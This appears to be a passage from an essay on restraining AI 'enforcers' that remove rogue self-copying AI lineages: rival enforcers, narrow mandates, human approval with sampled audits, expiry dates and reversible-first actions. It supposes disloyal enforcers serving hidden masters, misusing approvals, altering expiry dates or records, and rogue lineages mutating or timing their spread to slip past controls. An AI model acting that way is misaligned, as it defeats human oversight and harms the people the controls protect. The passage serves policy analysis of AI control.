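Society could keep all four restraints on its enforcers when facing the slower lineage, but even the four-hour delay would be serious against the faster one. Patching software and securing powerful chips would slow copying and leave more time for supervision, which would help protect people from their enforcers as well as from rogue AI.

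#### Rival enforcers

Garoupa and Klerman find in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that corruption is especially problematic when one enforcer has a monopoly. If enforcers came from several developers, each could report the others' abuses. In the corruption model, this would raise a corrupt enforcer's expected loss.

Competition alone may not prevent a coup. If two enforcers each have an independent 5% chance of serving a hidden master, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one does, but only a 0.25% chance that both do. Adding a second enforcer therefore raises the risk if either could do great harm alone, but greatly reduces it if neither can act without the other.

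Requiring agreement also affects accuracy. Suppose two enforcers each recognise 90% of rogue copies and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate programs, and their errors are independent. They would wrongly remove only 1% of legitimate programs, but they would agree on only 81% of rogue copies. They would disagree about another 18%, which people would have to examine. Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so the real reduction in wrongful removals would be smaller.

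#### Narrow mandates

An enforcer with a narrow mandate has little power to abuse, like a bee that can eat an egg but can't take over the hive. An AI enforcer might be allowed to remove only software that matches an approved description, and only from machines whose owners have signed up. One system could search for the software and another could remove it, so that neither could choose a target and attack it alone.

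A narrow mandate doesn't delay enforcers as long as the rogue lineage fits its description. Once the lineage changes, they have to wait for a new mandate, and a capable lineage would change on purpose. Officials could shorten the delay by describing behaviour, such as unauthorised copying, instead of particular files. But a broad description makes it easier for a dishonest enforcer to accuse legitimate programs.

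#### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve every removal is the most direct restraint on enforcers and the hardest to maintain in a large outbreak. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can decide 96 in an eight-hour day, so approving 100,000 removals in one day would take more than 1,000 reviewers. They would probably start approving cases without reading them, especially if the enforcers were usually right.

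People could instead approve a method and a list of eligible machines, much like the FBI's warrants for cleaning hacked computers. This would be much faster, but a disloyal enforcer could misuse the approval thousands of times before anyone reviewed its work. Checking a random sample of removals would help. If 1% of an enforcer's removals were abusive, reviewers who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one abusive removal, provided they could recognise it and the enforcer couldn't alter the records.

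#### Expiry dates

An enforcer's authority could lapse after, say, 90 days unless people renewed it. The enforcer could act just as quickly while its authority lasted, and people would have a regular chance to stop a programme that was no longer needed. Officials could avoid a gap in enforcement by starting the renewal early, but if they forgot, a rogue lineage could use the gap to spread. A lineage with access to the expiry date could wait until then to act.

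A capable enforcer, or whoever commanded it, might change an expiry date written into its software. The machines it enters should therefore reject its credentials after that date, and several independent organisations should issue new ones. The harder political problem is that officials may renew the enforcer's authority automatically, because nobody wants to be responsible for an outbreak that follows a refusal.

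#### Acting quickly within limits

Enforcers could be allowed to take reversible steps at once but need permission for anything permanent. They might pause a program or, as Hugging Face did in July, cut off network access, then wait for a person to approve any deletion.

Even a reversible step, such as disconnecting an opposition party, can do permanent damage if taken at the wrong moment, such as election day. Limiting how many machines enforcers could suspend without further approval would reduce this danger without slowing the first response. If the limit were 10,000, a lineage that started with one copy and doubled every hour would outgrow it in a little over 13 hours, and people would have to decide that day whether to raise the limit. A lineage that doubled every three days would take about 40 days, long enough for a court or a parliament to examine the evidence first.
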